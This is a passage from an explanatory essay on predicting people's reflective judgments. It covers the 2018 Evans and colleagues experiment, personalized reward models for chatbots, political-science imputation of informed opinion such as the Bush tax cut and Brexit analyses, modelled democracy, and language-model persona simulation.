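Now take Alice, who has given considered answers to two questions. Their loadings are 1 and −1, and her residuals are 0.2 and −0.1. With the loadings fixed and $\lambda = 1$, her factor is the $p$ that minimizes $(0.2-p)^2 + (-0.1+p)^2 + p^2$, which is

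$$p = \frac{(1)(0.2) + (-1)(-0.1)}{1^2 + (-1)^2 + 1} = \frac{0.3}{3} = 0.10$$

Without the penalty, her factor would be 0.15. The penalty pulls it towards zero, the average person's value, because two answers are weak evidence that she is unusual. If she had answered twenty questions in the same pattern, her factor would be 3.0/21, or about 0.14, so the penalty matters less as she answers more questions.

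A third question has an average of 0.40 and a loading of 2. The model predicts that Alice will end at $0.40 + 2 \times 0.10 = 0.60$. The loading also doubles any error in her factor, so if the factor is off by 0.05, the prediction is off by 0.10.

So far the model has not used her quick reaction to the third question. We can add a term for it:

$$\hat{y}_{uq} = \mu_q + p_u v_q + b\,(x_{uq} - \bar{x}_q)$$

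where $x_{uq}$ is her quick answer, $\bar{x}_q$ is the average quick answer to that question, and $b$ is a weight that sets how much of the difference carries over. Suppose her quick answer was 0.15 below average and $b$ is 0.4. The prediction falls by $0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.06$, to 0.54. (This assumes that her quick answers to the first two questions were average. Otherwise the new term would explain part of her residuals there, and her factor would change.)

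The program has to fit $b$ jointly with the factors. Distrustful people probably give higher answers on the third question both at first and later, so a weight fitted alone would include some of the effect of distrust. Adding the factor afterwards would count that part twice.

### New people and missing answers

A newcomer has no factor yet, so the model starts from $p_u = 0$ and predicts the question's average, adjusted for the newcomer's quick answer. Once the newcomer has given a few considered answers, the program can keep the loadings fixed and solve the same small equation it solved for Alice. A new question is harder to handle because nobody has answered it. It has no average or loading, so the model can't predict answers to it unless a program can estimate both from the wording.

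Missing answers can also mislead the model. The squared-error sum covers only the filled cells, which amounts to assuming that the missing answers would follow the same pattern. For example, 50 of 100 people might change their minds after reading a briefing. If those who changed found it interesting, 80% of them might come back to record a verdict, compared with 40% of the rest. The researchers would then have 60 verdicts, 40 of them changes, and see a rate of 67% when the true rate is 50%. Inviting ten thousand people would not help, because the same sort of person would stay away. Choosing at random whom to ask for a considered answer, and then working hard to get one from each of them, would help.

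A factor learned from people's quick answers may not explain their considered ones, and this is the most awkward problem for predicting reflection. Party loyalty may explain most of the difference between people in the first few seconds of judging a political claim, while trust in fact-checkers or the number of pages opened may matter more after an hour of research. If Alice and Bob have given identical quick answers to a hundred questions and no considered ones, a model with one set of factors per person has to predict identical verdicts for them, even if research would lead them to opposite conclusions.

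One could give each person separate factors for quick and considered answers, and learn how the two are related from people who have provided both. But that requires more of the considered answers, which are scarce.

### Fermi puzzles and political claims

Evans and colleagues tested the approach directly in 2018 on two kinds of question. In Fermi comparisons, named after a style of back-of-the-envelope estimation, participants judged, for example, whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the angle between a clock's hands at 1:45 is less than 15,000,000. In the other task, they judged whether a claim by an American politician or journalist, taken from the fact-checking site Politifact, was true. They gave a probability three times for each question, with up to about four minutes in total for a Fermi comparison and eight for a political claim. They were given a search engine only for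 the political claims.

More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments. On Fermi, 619 people answered 2,379 different questions between them, and on Politifact, 594 people judged 1,769 statements. The median participant answered only five questions on each task. After a pilot with paid online workers, the researchers switched to volunteers from social media who wanted to improve their probability judgments. They had found it hard to pay people for effort without also rewarding them for looking up the answers.

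The algorithms had to predict slow judgments that the researchers had set aside at random. To simulate a setting where slow judgments are hard to collect, the researchers also masked (hid) many of those left for training. Light masking left slow judgments for 10% of person-question pairs, and heavy masking left them for only 3%. The researchers kept most of the quick judgments.

They tried five ways of predicting:

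- K-nearest neighbours looks for the people whose answers are most similar and combines theirs.
- SVD, short for singular value decomposition, is a latent-factor model much like the one above. For both SVD and nearest neighbours, the researchers entered "Alice after 15 seconds" and "Alice after four minutes" as two different people.
- Neural collaborative filtering feeds hidden numbers for the person and the question into a neural network, which outputs the whole sequence of judgments.
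- A linear version of the neural model forces the judgments to change in a straight line over time.
- Hierarchical linear regression pools everyone's judgments about a question and fits a trend over time. It uses neither the person's identity nor the wording of the question.

For comparison, "clairvoyant" predicts the true answer with full confidence, and "clairvoyant mean" predicts the probability people typically give to true claims if the claim is true, or to false claims if it is false. The numbers are average squared errors, so lower is better.

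| Method | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, no masking | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear neural | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Neural | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
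| Hierarchical linear regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

With all the training data available, the best method without access to the truth was the regression that ignored who the person was. It did modestly better than always guessing 50%, reducing the root-mean-square error from 37 percentage points to 31 on Fermi and from 37 to 35 on Politifact.

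I wouldn't read much into the regression's small lead over SVD, because on Fermi, SVD's error fell by 0.001 when heavy masking removed more of its training data, which can only be luck. So the table shows neither benefit nor harm from knowing the person.

The results are more favorable to the idea of replacing slow judgments with quick ones. With 97% of the slow labels masked, the best Fermi error was 0.112. The improvement over guessing 50% fell from 0.040 to 0.026, still nearly two thirds as large.

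The clairvoyant mean also shows that other people's judgments predicted a person's verdict better than the truth did on Fermi, while the truth was the better predictor on Politifact. A program that could check the Politifact claims would have beaten every real method in the table. The researchers tried language models, but with so little training data the models overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples. Present-day language models can look up many such claims, so this obstacle is much smaller now.

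The design limits what the test can show about using a person's quick reaction to predict their slow judgment. For each slow judgment in the test, the researchers removed the same person's medium judgment of that question from the training data, and in 80% of cases they removed the quick one too. The algorithms therefore usually had to predict Alice's verdict on a claim without her first reaction to it. The table also has no quick-answer baseline. The results show how well a person's verdict can be predicted from other people's answers and the person's own answers to other questions, but very little about the $b$ term in the model above. Ought put the responses online, so someone could still compare the algorithms with a quick-answer baseline.

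### What went wrong, and the proposed repairs

Evans and colleagues were blunt about their data, which they called unlikely to be a good testing ground. They found three main faults.

Quick and slow judgments were too similar. Many quick answers started at 50% and then moved towards certainty in one direction or the other, while confident quick answers seldom changed. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They recommended tasks that need more thought and research, where each bit of extra work makes the answer slightly better, because people tend not to make an effort that only helps at the very end.

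People were also hard to tell apart. Evans and colleagues ranked participants by their accuracy on a random half of their Fermi answers and then checked the other half. The top two thirds could all have been equally skilled, which isn't surprising with a median of five answers each. The answer format made the problem worse, because participants chose from 20 probabilities and usually rated true claims between 60% and 100%, which left little room for individual differences. The researchers proposed collecting many more answers per person, adding practice questions, making the wording clearer, and asking for richer responses such as ratings or written reviews. They also suggested questions that are partly about taste. They had tried asking machine-learning researchers how useful a paper would be for their own work, but too few volunteers answered.

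Finally, the algorithms could not make use of the questions' wording, because fewer than 2,500 questions per task are too few to learn which ones people find hard. The researchers proposed either using millions of questions, mostly with quick answers, or choosing a subject where a pretrained language model would be useful. They also proposed recording the steps people take while deliberating, such as their web searches.

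A careful label for a video lecture might take an expert two hours and cost $100, according to a guess in a set of slides on the project, also called *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018). At that price, the roughly 6,200 slow Fermi judgments would have cost about $620,000.

### When does it help to know the person?

Most later work has instead used such models to fit a chatbot's answers to each user. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a single reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. A personalized reward model scores the same answer differently for different users.

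*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains when distinguishing between users should help. Suppose half of a group choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and the other half choose B 90% of the time. A model that doesn't distinguish between users can predict at most 50% of their choices correctly, while one that does can reach 90%. If everyone chooses A 90% of the time, both kinds of model can reach 90%, but the personalized one may need more training data because it has more to learn. This fits the 2018 result, since participants were all aiming at the same facts and a model could ignore who they were without losing much accuracy.

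Barreto and colleagues also calculate how the data should be spread. Say $m$ people each judge $n$ examples. With many people, their limit on the gap between a model's average error in training and its average error across the whole population is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where $W$ is how much the error varies within a person, $B$ is how much it varies between people, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. More examples per person shrink $W/n$ but leave $B$ untouched. For a fixed number of judgments, the limit is lowest when every judgment comes from a newly drawn person.

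This is compatible with the 2018 advice to collect more from each participant. Learning which factors exist and how they load on each question requires many people, but placing Alice on those factors still requires answers from her.

### Low-rank reward models

The data for a reward model are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a note of which one the user preferred. The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into choices. If user $u$'s score for answer A is $r_u(A)$, then

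$$P(u \text{ prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_u(A) - r_u(B))}}$$

A low-rank reward model computes each user's score as a weighted sum of a few base scores that all users share, so that $r_u(A) = \sum_k w_{uk}\,\phi_k(A)$. The weights $w_{uk}$ correspond to Alice's factor, and the base scores $\phi_k(A)$ to the loadings. But here a language model computes the base scores from the text, so the method also works for prompts and answers that nobody has judged before.

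Suppose there are two base scores, one for brevity and one for detail. Answer A gets 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, and answer B gets 0 and 1. Alice weights brevity at 0.2 and detail at 0.8, so she scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.8, and has a 40% chance of choosing A. Bob weights them at 0.7 and 0.3, so he scores A at 1.4 and B at 0.3, and has a 75% chance of choosing A.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) proposed a model of this kind in which a user's weights must add up to one and cannot be negative. For a new user, the program keeps the base scores and fits only the weights. The researchers tested the model on PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries during live conversations with chatbots. They reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a single model shared by all users. That would be a large gain from fewer than four training examples per person.

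LoRe's published accuracies have not held up. The LoRe researchers told Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*) that a bug in the published data preparation had affected them. When Eldagla's team ran LoRe on the Community Alignment dataset, it memorized the training pairs, getting 99.5% of them right but only about 61% of new ones. The ready-made reward model it started from did better, at 64%.

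Eldagla and colleagues then asked how much the personal part of such a model contributes. They wrote each user's weights as $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, where $\bar{w}$ is shared by everyone and $\delta_u$ is a personal deviation, and penalized large contributions to the score from either part. After fitting the model, they could set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measure the change in accuracy. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 pairs each, the model was right about 67% of the time, and the personal deviations changed that by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Neither removing the penalty on the deviations nor looking only at the 37 users with at least 250 pairs changed this result. For new users with five judged pairs, fitting a personal deviation made predictions about 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the shared weights alone.

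The null result could mean that the method misses personal preferences that exist. To check, the researchers invented 60 users with known and often opposite tastes. A single shared direction of preference predicted 52% of new pairs correctly, while a direction fitted to each user predicted 91%. They also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can find strong, consistent differences with this much data, but it could have missed differences that are weak or depend on the topic.

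### Allowing for uncertainty about the person

A few choices aren't enough to determine a person's hidden weights exactly, so variational models describe each user by a range of plausible values instead of a single value. An encoder network takes the user's past choices and outputs the centre and spread of that range, and a second network predicts new choices from values drawn from it. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes ranges that are far from a standard starting range, which represents a user the model has no information about.

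That penalty can stop the model from personalizing its predictions. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that variational preference learning, an influential method, often suffers from posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same range for everyone and the rest of the model predicts from the text alone. Kim and Kim detected the collapse by inventing an opposite for each user, who rejects everything the user chose. The centre of the opposite user's range had the reverse sign in a working model but was the same as the original user's in a collapsed one.

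Their repair trains the encoder to produce that reversal. On data with four simulated types of user, such as those who care most about honesty or most about following instructions, variational preference learning scored 57.1%, the repaired version 62.2%, and a single model for everyone 57.4%. Anyone who claims to predict individuals could check for collapse with little effort.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the variational approach with low-rank scores. Each past choice gives an estimate of the user's hidden numbers, and more certain estimates get more weight. If one choice gives an estimate of 0.6 with a variance of 1 for one of these numbers, and another gives 0 with a variance of 0.5, the combined estimate is 0.2 with a variance of 1/3.

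The method of Lee and colleagues also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the base scores that matter to a user differ about a pair of answers. If a user's score for answer A is 1 higher than for answer B, an ordinary model gives A a 73% chance. If the base scores differ about that pair with a variance of 4, the method lowers this to 65%. Without this step, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the 60.1% of a single model for everyone. With it, the predicted probabilities were also closer to how often people made the predicted choice, with an average gap of 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the single model.

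| Data | Who made the choices | One model for everyone | With personal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Lee and colleagues) | People chatting with language models | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Reddit summaries (Lee and colleagues) | Workers comparing two summaries | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | People in five countries | about 67% | about 67% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version (Lee and colleagues) | Simulated users | 90.4% | 95.3% |
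| UltraFeedback, four types (Kim and Kim) | Simulated users | 57.4% | 62.2% |

Personal terms add about five points for simulated users, whose tastes are fixed by design, and at most two for real people. When Lee and colleagues ran LoRe on PRISM themselves, it reached 60.0%, slightly below the single model. This result agrees with the correction by Eldagla and colleagues. These comparisons don't include a noise ceiling, so we can't tell how much improvement is still possible.

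One trial with real people looks more encouraging. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts, each with two answers. They used each volunteer's first 15 choices to estimate that person's weights. For the other 15 prompts, volunteers chose between an unchanged GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to them, and they preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But no volunteer saw an answer adapted to someone else, so we can't tell how many of the adaptations suited that volunteer in particular and how many may have been improvements that most people would like.

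Shenfeld and colleagues' way of choosing questions may be more useful for predicting reflection. Their program picks each pair of answers so that the user's choice between them will reduce uncertainty about the user's weights as much as possible. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Needing that many fewer questions would matter a lot if each choice took hours of deliberation.

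### Quick labels

The human choices behind these numbers are mostly quick reactions. PRISM's participants gave their feedback in the middle of a conversation. The workers who compared Reddit summaries had to read a post first, but Bose and colleagues report an average of about 4,000 labelled pairs per worker, so they probably didn't deliberate long over each pair. The simulated users' labels came from language models or other reward models, not from human judgments. None of these datasets pairs a person's quick choice with the same person's choice after reflection, so a model trained on them predicts quick reactions from other quick reactions.

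Many of the models also assume that a user's preferences are stable, which leaves nothing else to predict. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, replace the hidden numbers with a short written summary of what a user likes. They explicitly assume that a user's core preferences are fairly stable, so that a program can infer them once and reuse them. That assumption is reasonable for a preference like wanting bullet points. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that what people want changes with their expertise, their mood and the urgency of the matter, and that a fixed reward model cannot follow these changes. In this sense, Alice is a different user after five days of reading about state budgets than she was after 20 seconds.

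Still, newer work has made several of the changes that Evans and colleagues proposed. Pretrained language models now supply features of a question that a model could not learn from 2,500 examples. Some datasets contain hundreds or thousands of judgments per person, on matters of taste as well as fact. Individuals are still not easy to predict. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy on individual preferences in every subject area. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models on human ratings of personalized answers and got a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. However, the trained raters agreed only moderately with one another, and the user is the right person to judge a personalized answer.

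The fix still needed is a task in which reflection changes many answers and both the quick and the considered answer are recorded for each person. The work most similar to the 2018 plan is *PerSPL* (2026), which supplements a few choices from each user with a large pool of unjudged responses, predicts how each user would have judged them, and trains on those predictions. In the 2018 plan, the easily collected extra data were the person's own quick answers.

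## Estimating a better-informed view from similar people

Political scientists also had very few considered answers to work with, so they instead used the opinions of people who already know a lot about politics. If one of these people otherwise resembles Alice, that person's opinion is a clue to what Alice would think if she knew as much.

Informed-opinion imputation uses regression to estimate what a person would think if they knew more, based on the opinions of similar people who do. Larry Bartels published a version in 1996, as did Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter. Scott Althaus developed the method in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) and a 2003 book. The method requires only one ordinary survey, and respondents don't have to reflect on anything.

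### Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum

Survey respondents report their opinions and background, and take a short test of political knowledge, with questions such as what office a named person holds or which party controls Congress. The test score, $K$, runs from 0 for no correct answers to 1 for all correct.

A program then fits a formula for the probability $p$ that a person supports some policy:

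$$p = a + bK + \sum_j c_j X_j + \sum_j d_j X_j K$$

Each $X_j$ represents a fact about the person's background, such as 1 for a homeowner and 0 for anyone else. The number $c_j$ is how much this fact changes support among people who score zero on the test, and $d_j$ is how much it changes the effect of knowledge. Without the last sum, the formula would give knowledge the same effect on rich and poor, or on Democrats and Republicans.

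For any one person the background facts are fixed, so the formula reduces to a base level plus a slope times $K$. Suppose the question is about a carbon tax, and people with Alice's background have a base level of 0.40 and a slope of 0.30. Alice scores 0.2 on the test. The model gives her a probability of $0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.2 = 0.46$ of supporting the tax now, and $0.40 + 0.30 \times 1 = 0.70$ if she were fully informed. The researcher repeats this for every respondent and averages the fully informed probabilities. The information effect is the gap between that average and actual support.

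(In practice, researchers mostly use logistic regression, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The same gain in knowledge then moves someone near 50% further than someone near 0% or 100%.)

"Fully informed" here only means getting every question on the test right, and in some surveys the test has about half a dozen questions.

### Two people, one prediction

Bob has the same background as Alice and the same test score, but he supports the carbon tax and she opposes it. The model gives both of them 0.70.

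Adding people's stated views to the formula doesn't help. With only one survey, the stated view is what the formula has to predict, so using it as a predictor would give a perfect fit and leave nothing for knowledge to explain. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) similarly argues for leaving people's attitudes out of the model, because holding them constant would rule out in advance any effect of information.

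We can infer little about Alice from the 0.70. Of 100 people with her background and score, 46 support the tax today, and the model predicts that 70 would if they were fully informed. That could happen with as few as 24 people changing their minds, if they were all opponents, or as many as 84, if all 54 opponents and 30 of the 46 supporters switched sides. A rule that predicts no change could therefore be right about 76% of them or only 16%.

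We can narrow this down by assuming that knowledge never turns anyone in the group against the tax. Then all the current supporters still support it, and 24 of the 54 opponents switch. Bob's probability is then 100%, and Alice's is 24/54, or 44%. These estimates are much more useful than 70% for both, but we can't check the assumption with a single survey. We would need answers from the same people before and after they learned more.

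Regression leaves an error term, the part of people's answers that the formula doesn't account for. The economist Bryan Caplan, who likes the method, suggested in a 2008 Econlib post that "person-specific preferences" would be a better name for the error term. He argued that these preferences matter less in politics because everyone has to live with the same policy, so the distribution of opinion is all we need.

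### What the simulations found

Althaus's 2003 book applied the method to a wide range of American survey questions. According to Ahlstrom-Vij's summary, fully informed opinion was more dovish and more interventionist on foreign policy. It was less conservative on social, environmental and equal-rights issues, but more conservative on moral questions and the proper limits of government.

Public support for a position shifted by 6.5 percentage points on average, while an individual's probability of supporting it shifted by an average of 12.8 points. The first number is smaller because individual shifts partly cancel. If the probability rises 12.8 points for three quarters of people and falls 12.8 points for the rest, public support rises by only 6.4 points. Individual shifts were largest on taxes and spending (15.7 points) and abortion (14.6). None of these numbers is the share of people who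 would change their minds, which the method can't estimate.

Effects on elections tend to be smaller. Bartels estimated that in six US presidential elections, Democrats did almost two points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. The same candidate would have won each time. Similar simulations found that the outcome would probably have changed in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones, where voters had more parties to move between.

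### Comparison with a deliberative poll

These estimates describe a hypothetical, better-informed public, so it would be good to compare them with people who really did learn more. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the regression method with a deliberative poll on the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects individual opinions across a range of major policies, and that most of these effects cancel out across the public, though substantial shifts remain on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis describes the two sets of estimates as broadly similar.

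That is decent support for using the method to estimate public opinion. For individuals, both methods indicate that knowledge matters a lot, but this is much weaker agreement than picking out the same people. Two methods could both put informed support at 70% and still disagree widely about which people that includes. A test for individuals would compare each respondent's imputed probability with their answer at the end of the poll, and check whether it predicted that answer better than assuming no change.

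It's also not obvious that the two methods should agree, because they describe different reflection protocols. A deliberative poll lasts a few days. Althaus argued that a well-informed person's habits of thought, and the background facts they use to interpret new ones, take much longer to acquire. If he is right, the regression estimates what Alice would think after years of following politics.

Opinions can also change in a poll for reasons other than knowledge. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at a nationally representative event. Well-justified arguments that participants addressed directly to one another consistently predicted opinion change, which Westwood attributes to this persuasion rather than to gains in knowledge. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which coded 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups, likewise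 found that support voiced in a group predicted where its opinion moved, especially when speakers justified it well. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, tested five possible mechanisms and found none that explained the changes across issues. So when the regression and the poll give similar totals, they may do so for different reasons.

### Is it the knowledge?

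People who do well on political knowledge tests differ from other people in many ways. They may be more interested in politics, more trusting of institutions, or more likely to have grown up in a family that argued about the news. If one of these traits affects opinion and the model leaves it out, the model will attribute its effect to knowledge. The calculation can't reveal this error, because it would produce an estimate even if height replaced knowledge.

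Defenders reply that the tests do measure how informed people are. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that scores on as few as five questions tend to correlate with interviewers' independent ratings of people's knowledge and with political participation. People who know a lot about one area of politics also tend to know a lot about others, so the exact choice of questions matters less than it might seem.

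Ahlstrom-Vij adds that Althaus's individual effects were larger for groups who are usually less informed, such as high-school dropouts and the poor. I don't find this very persuasive. The model moves everyone to the same maximum score, so people who start lower are moved further. We would expect the same pattern from any test on which those groups score badly, whatever it measured.

The UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows how much the choice of background variables can matter. Ahlstrom-Vij used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people that asked how they had voted and included six knowledge questions, two of which he dropped because they were too easy. His main model controlled for party, union membership and background characteristics such as age, income, education and region. He fitted it again without party and union membership, and a third time with an added measure of authoritarian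 attitudes, based on questions about matters like the death penalty.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, applied a more explicitly causal method to the same survey. They counted the 26% of respondents who reached the top knowledge score as informed and everyone else as uninformed. Then they weighted respondents so that the two groups were alike in gender, age, income and education, and fitted one model with party loyalty and one without.

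| Model | Remain vote before adjustment | Remain vote if fully informed |
|---|---|---|
| Ahlstrom-Vij, main model | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Ahlstrom-Vij, without party or union membership | 49.4% | 55.7% |
| Ahlstrom-Vij, with authoritarian attitudes | 49.4% | 51.9% |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, with party | 48.1% | 57.8% |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, without party | 48.1% | 58.7% |

The effect is towards Remain in all five models, which is reassuring about its direction. But its size ranges from 2.5 to 10.6 points, and adding authoritarian attitudes to the main model halved it.

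Whether to include those attitudes depends on what causes what. If learning about politics makes people less authoritarian, and that makes them favour Remain, then holding authoritarian attitudes constant hides part of the effect of knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij leans towards this view. But if people with an authoritarian temperament both learn less about politics and prefer Leave, then leaving those attitudes out exaggerates the effect. Both could be partly true, and a single survey can't separate them. Weighting doesn't solve this either, because it only balances measured characteristics.

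Knowledge may affect people differently even when they share the same background. Panish (2025), in *Informed or Overwhelmed?*, separated the amount of political information people consume from their cognitive ability. Among people with low ability, those who consumed more information had less stable and less consistent opinions, mainly on technical issues. Panish measured how much information people consumed, not their scores on a knowledge test, so this isn't a direct test of imputation. Still, it suggests that more information would not bring some people closer to the settled view of a well-informed person with a similar background.

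### Comparing people is not watching them learn

Even with a perfect list of background variables, the fact that informed people like Alice support the tax wouldn't establish that Alice would support it if she became informed. One reason is that opinions can lead people to acquire knowledge. Caplan's example is that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more reptiles, but probably because they already liked them. He thought this was less of a problem in politics, since few people study international trade for fun. That seems right for trade policy, but less so for an issue like abortion or gun control, where strong feelings might well be why someone started reading.

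Following people as they learn can also give a different result. Bartels's simulations implied that voters' ignorance slightly helped Democratic candidates, but researchers summarizing their own work for LSE (2014) reported that people's attitudes shift *towards* the Democratic Party as they gain political knowledge. The two projects may differ in more than method, so the second doesn't clearly refute the first, but it is a reason not to assume that the two kinds of evidence will match.

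Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen note that Alice might have voted differently had she known some fact, even if telling her the fact would change nothing because she would refuse to believe it. They therefore offer their estimates as a way to check how sensitive a result is to voters' knowledge, not as a way to change anyone's mind. This is a serious limitation for predicting what someone would conclude after reflection, because the imputed view describes an Alice who has already absorbed the information, while most reflection protocols only present it to her.

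### The Bush tax cut

In 2001 President George W. Bush signed a large tax cut. In a 2002 survey, two thirds of Americans who offered an opinion on it were in favour. Bartels found that better-informed respondents were less favourable, and concluded in a 2005 article that the public's strong support was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance".

Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, reanalysed the same data. Bartels's earlier election model had let knowledge affect different kinds of voters differently, but his tax-cut model assumed it affected everyone the same way. Lupia and colleagues fitted separate models for liberals and conservatives, and for Democrats and Republicans. Support for the cut was 89% among Republicans whom the interviewer had rated average or below for political information, and 96% among those rated very high. Among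 conservatives, it rose from 82% to 88%. Neither increase was statistically significant after they controlled for income and other factors. Among Democrats and liberals, support fell from roughly half to somewhat over a third.

Suppose an electorate is half Republican and half Democratic, and more information raises Republican support from 89% to 96% but lowers Democratic support from 50% to 35%. Total support then falls from 69.5% to 65.5%. A model with one slope could get that total right by lowering everyone's support by 4 points, but it would be wrong about the direction of the change for every Republican.

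Bartels replied in *Homer Gets a Warm Hug* (2007) that his critics' analysis, like his own, implied that a fully informed public would have been lukewarm at best about the tax cut. He also objected to the assumption that people's reasons for their opinions must be good ones, since some reasons are misinformed or irrational.

I think Bartels and Lupia and colleagues are both right, because they are partly answering different questions. Bartels's claim is about the total, and separate slopes needn't overturn it. Lupia and colleagues are right that informed individuals can weigh growth against equality differently, and that knowing more may only make those differences clearer. When the method is used to predict one person, it should let the slope vary with that person's politics, although each additional slope is estimated from fewer people and is therefore less precise.

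### Running an election through the model

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using imputation to decide elections. Everyone could still take part, but instead of casting a ballot, each voter would state their preferences in an interview and answer some factual questions. A statistical model would estimate how each voter would have chosen if fully informed, and the average of those estimates would determine the result. Where reasonable people disagree about which variables to include, officials could average several models. He calls this modelled democracy and presents it as a pilot study for an idea that deserves more investigation.

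He mainly wants to deal with public ignorance without taking the vote away from anyone. Proposals to restrict voting to knowledgeable people face the objection that such people are disproportionately rich and well educated, and may share the biases of their class. The model is meant to avoid this by estimating what each person would want if they knew more but had the same income, religion and region.

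An obvious objection is that the result would reflect preferences nobody has expressed. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that our real preferences are the informed ones. He considers a voter who backs cutting immigration only because she thinks it will help the economy, and then learns that it will do the opposite. She would regret her vote, and more personally than she would regret a stranger's identical vote. He takes this to show that she had acted against what she wanted all along. The argument works well here because she has one clear goal and one false belief. It is harder to apply to people whose goals conflict or would change as they learned more.

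Another worry is that "informed" voters may simply be better at following their party's leaders. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people take cues from politicians who share their basic values, so following those cues may be a sensible division of labour. He accepts that the modelled public would be more polarized, but argues that a model that removed deep disagreements would no longer represent the people who have them.

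The philosopher David Estlund raised the worry that some unmeasured factor accompanies education and skews the views of educated people. Ahlstrom-Vij says that the same worry applies to knowledge tests. He replies that critics who can name the factor are asking for a better model, and that otherwise they are demanding a certainty that no electoral system could offer. That reply is fair against a purely hypothetical bias, but critics can point to his own referendum example, where one debatable variable halved the effect. In a close vote, whoever chose the variables could decide the winner.

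The tax-cut dispute also raises a problem for the main referendum model, which has a single slope for knowledge and so assumes that information moves every voter towards Remain. Giving each group its own slope would fix that. But if knowledge is also scored as pass or fail, the estimate of a group's informed opinion is just the average opinion of the members who passed. Those who failed would count towards the size of their group, but their answers would not be used. The system would then look a lot like the restricted franchise that Ahlstrom-Vij set out to avoid. His single-slope model uses everyone's answers, but it has to assume that information affects everyone in the same way.

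He also expects voters to accept the results, because long interviews would make them feel heard. The research he cites suggests that people can accept a decision that goes against them if they feel someone has listened. But they may not feel heard after learning that a model had counted them as 70% in favour of something they had just said they opposed.

Ahlstrom-Vij does not extend the proposal to private choices such as whom to marry or which career to follow. He argues that decisions about one's own life deserve more protection from interference than voting, which affects everyone else. Caplan's point about the error term is a statistical reason for the same limit. If 70% of well-informed people with Nadia's background would take the job in another city, she still doesn't know whether she is more like them or the other 30%.

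## Language models that simulate a person's change of mind

A language model can read the transcript of a long interview in which Nadia talks about her career, her partner and the last time she moved, whereas a regression can only use facts about her that someone has turned into numbers. Persona simulation means prompting or training a language model to answer as a described person would. To predict what Nadia would conclude after reflection, the model also has to simulate her reflection.

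### Description, reflection, answer

The model first needs a description of the person. This can be a list of demographic facts, a paragraph the person wrote about themselves, their answers to earlier questions, or an interview transcript. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, point out that when a description leaves out something relevant, the model fills the gap with assumptions and often ends up acting like a generic user. They had models re-enact real people's conversations with chatbots from written descriptions, and then had the descriptions rewritten to fix whatever the simulation got wrong. One round of rewriting raised the average similarity score from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10, with the same simulating model throughout. (The rewriting program could compare its results with the real conversation.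 A forecaster of verdicts has nothing similar to check against.)

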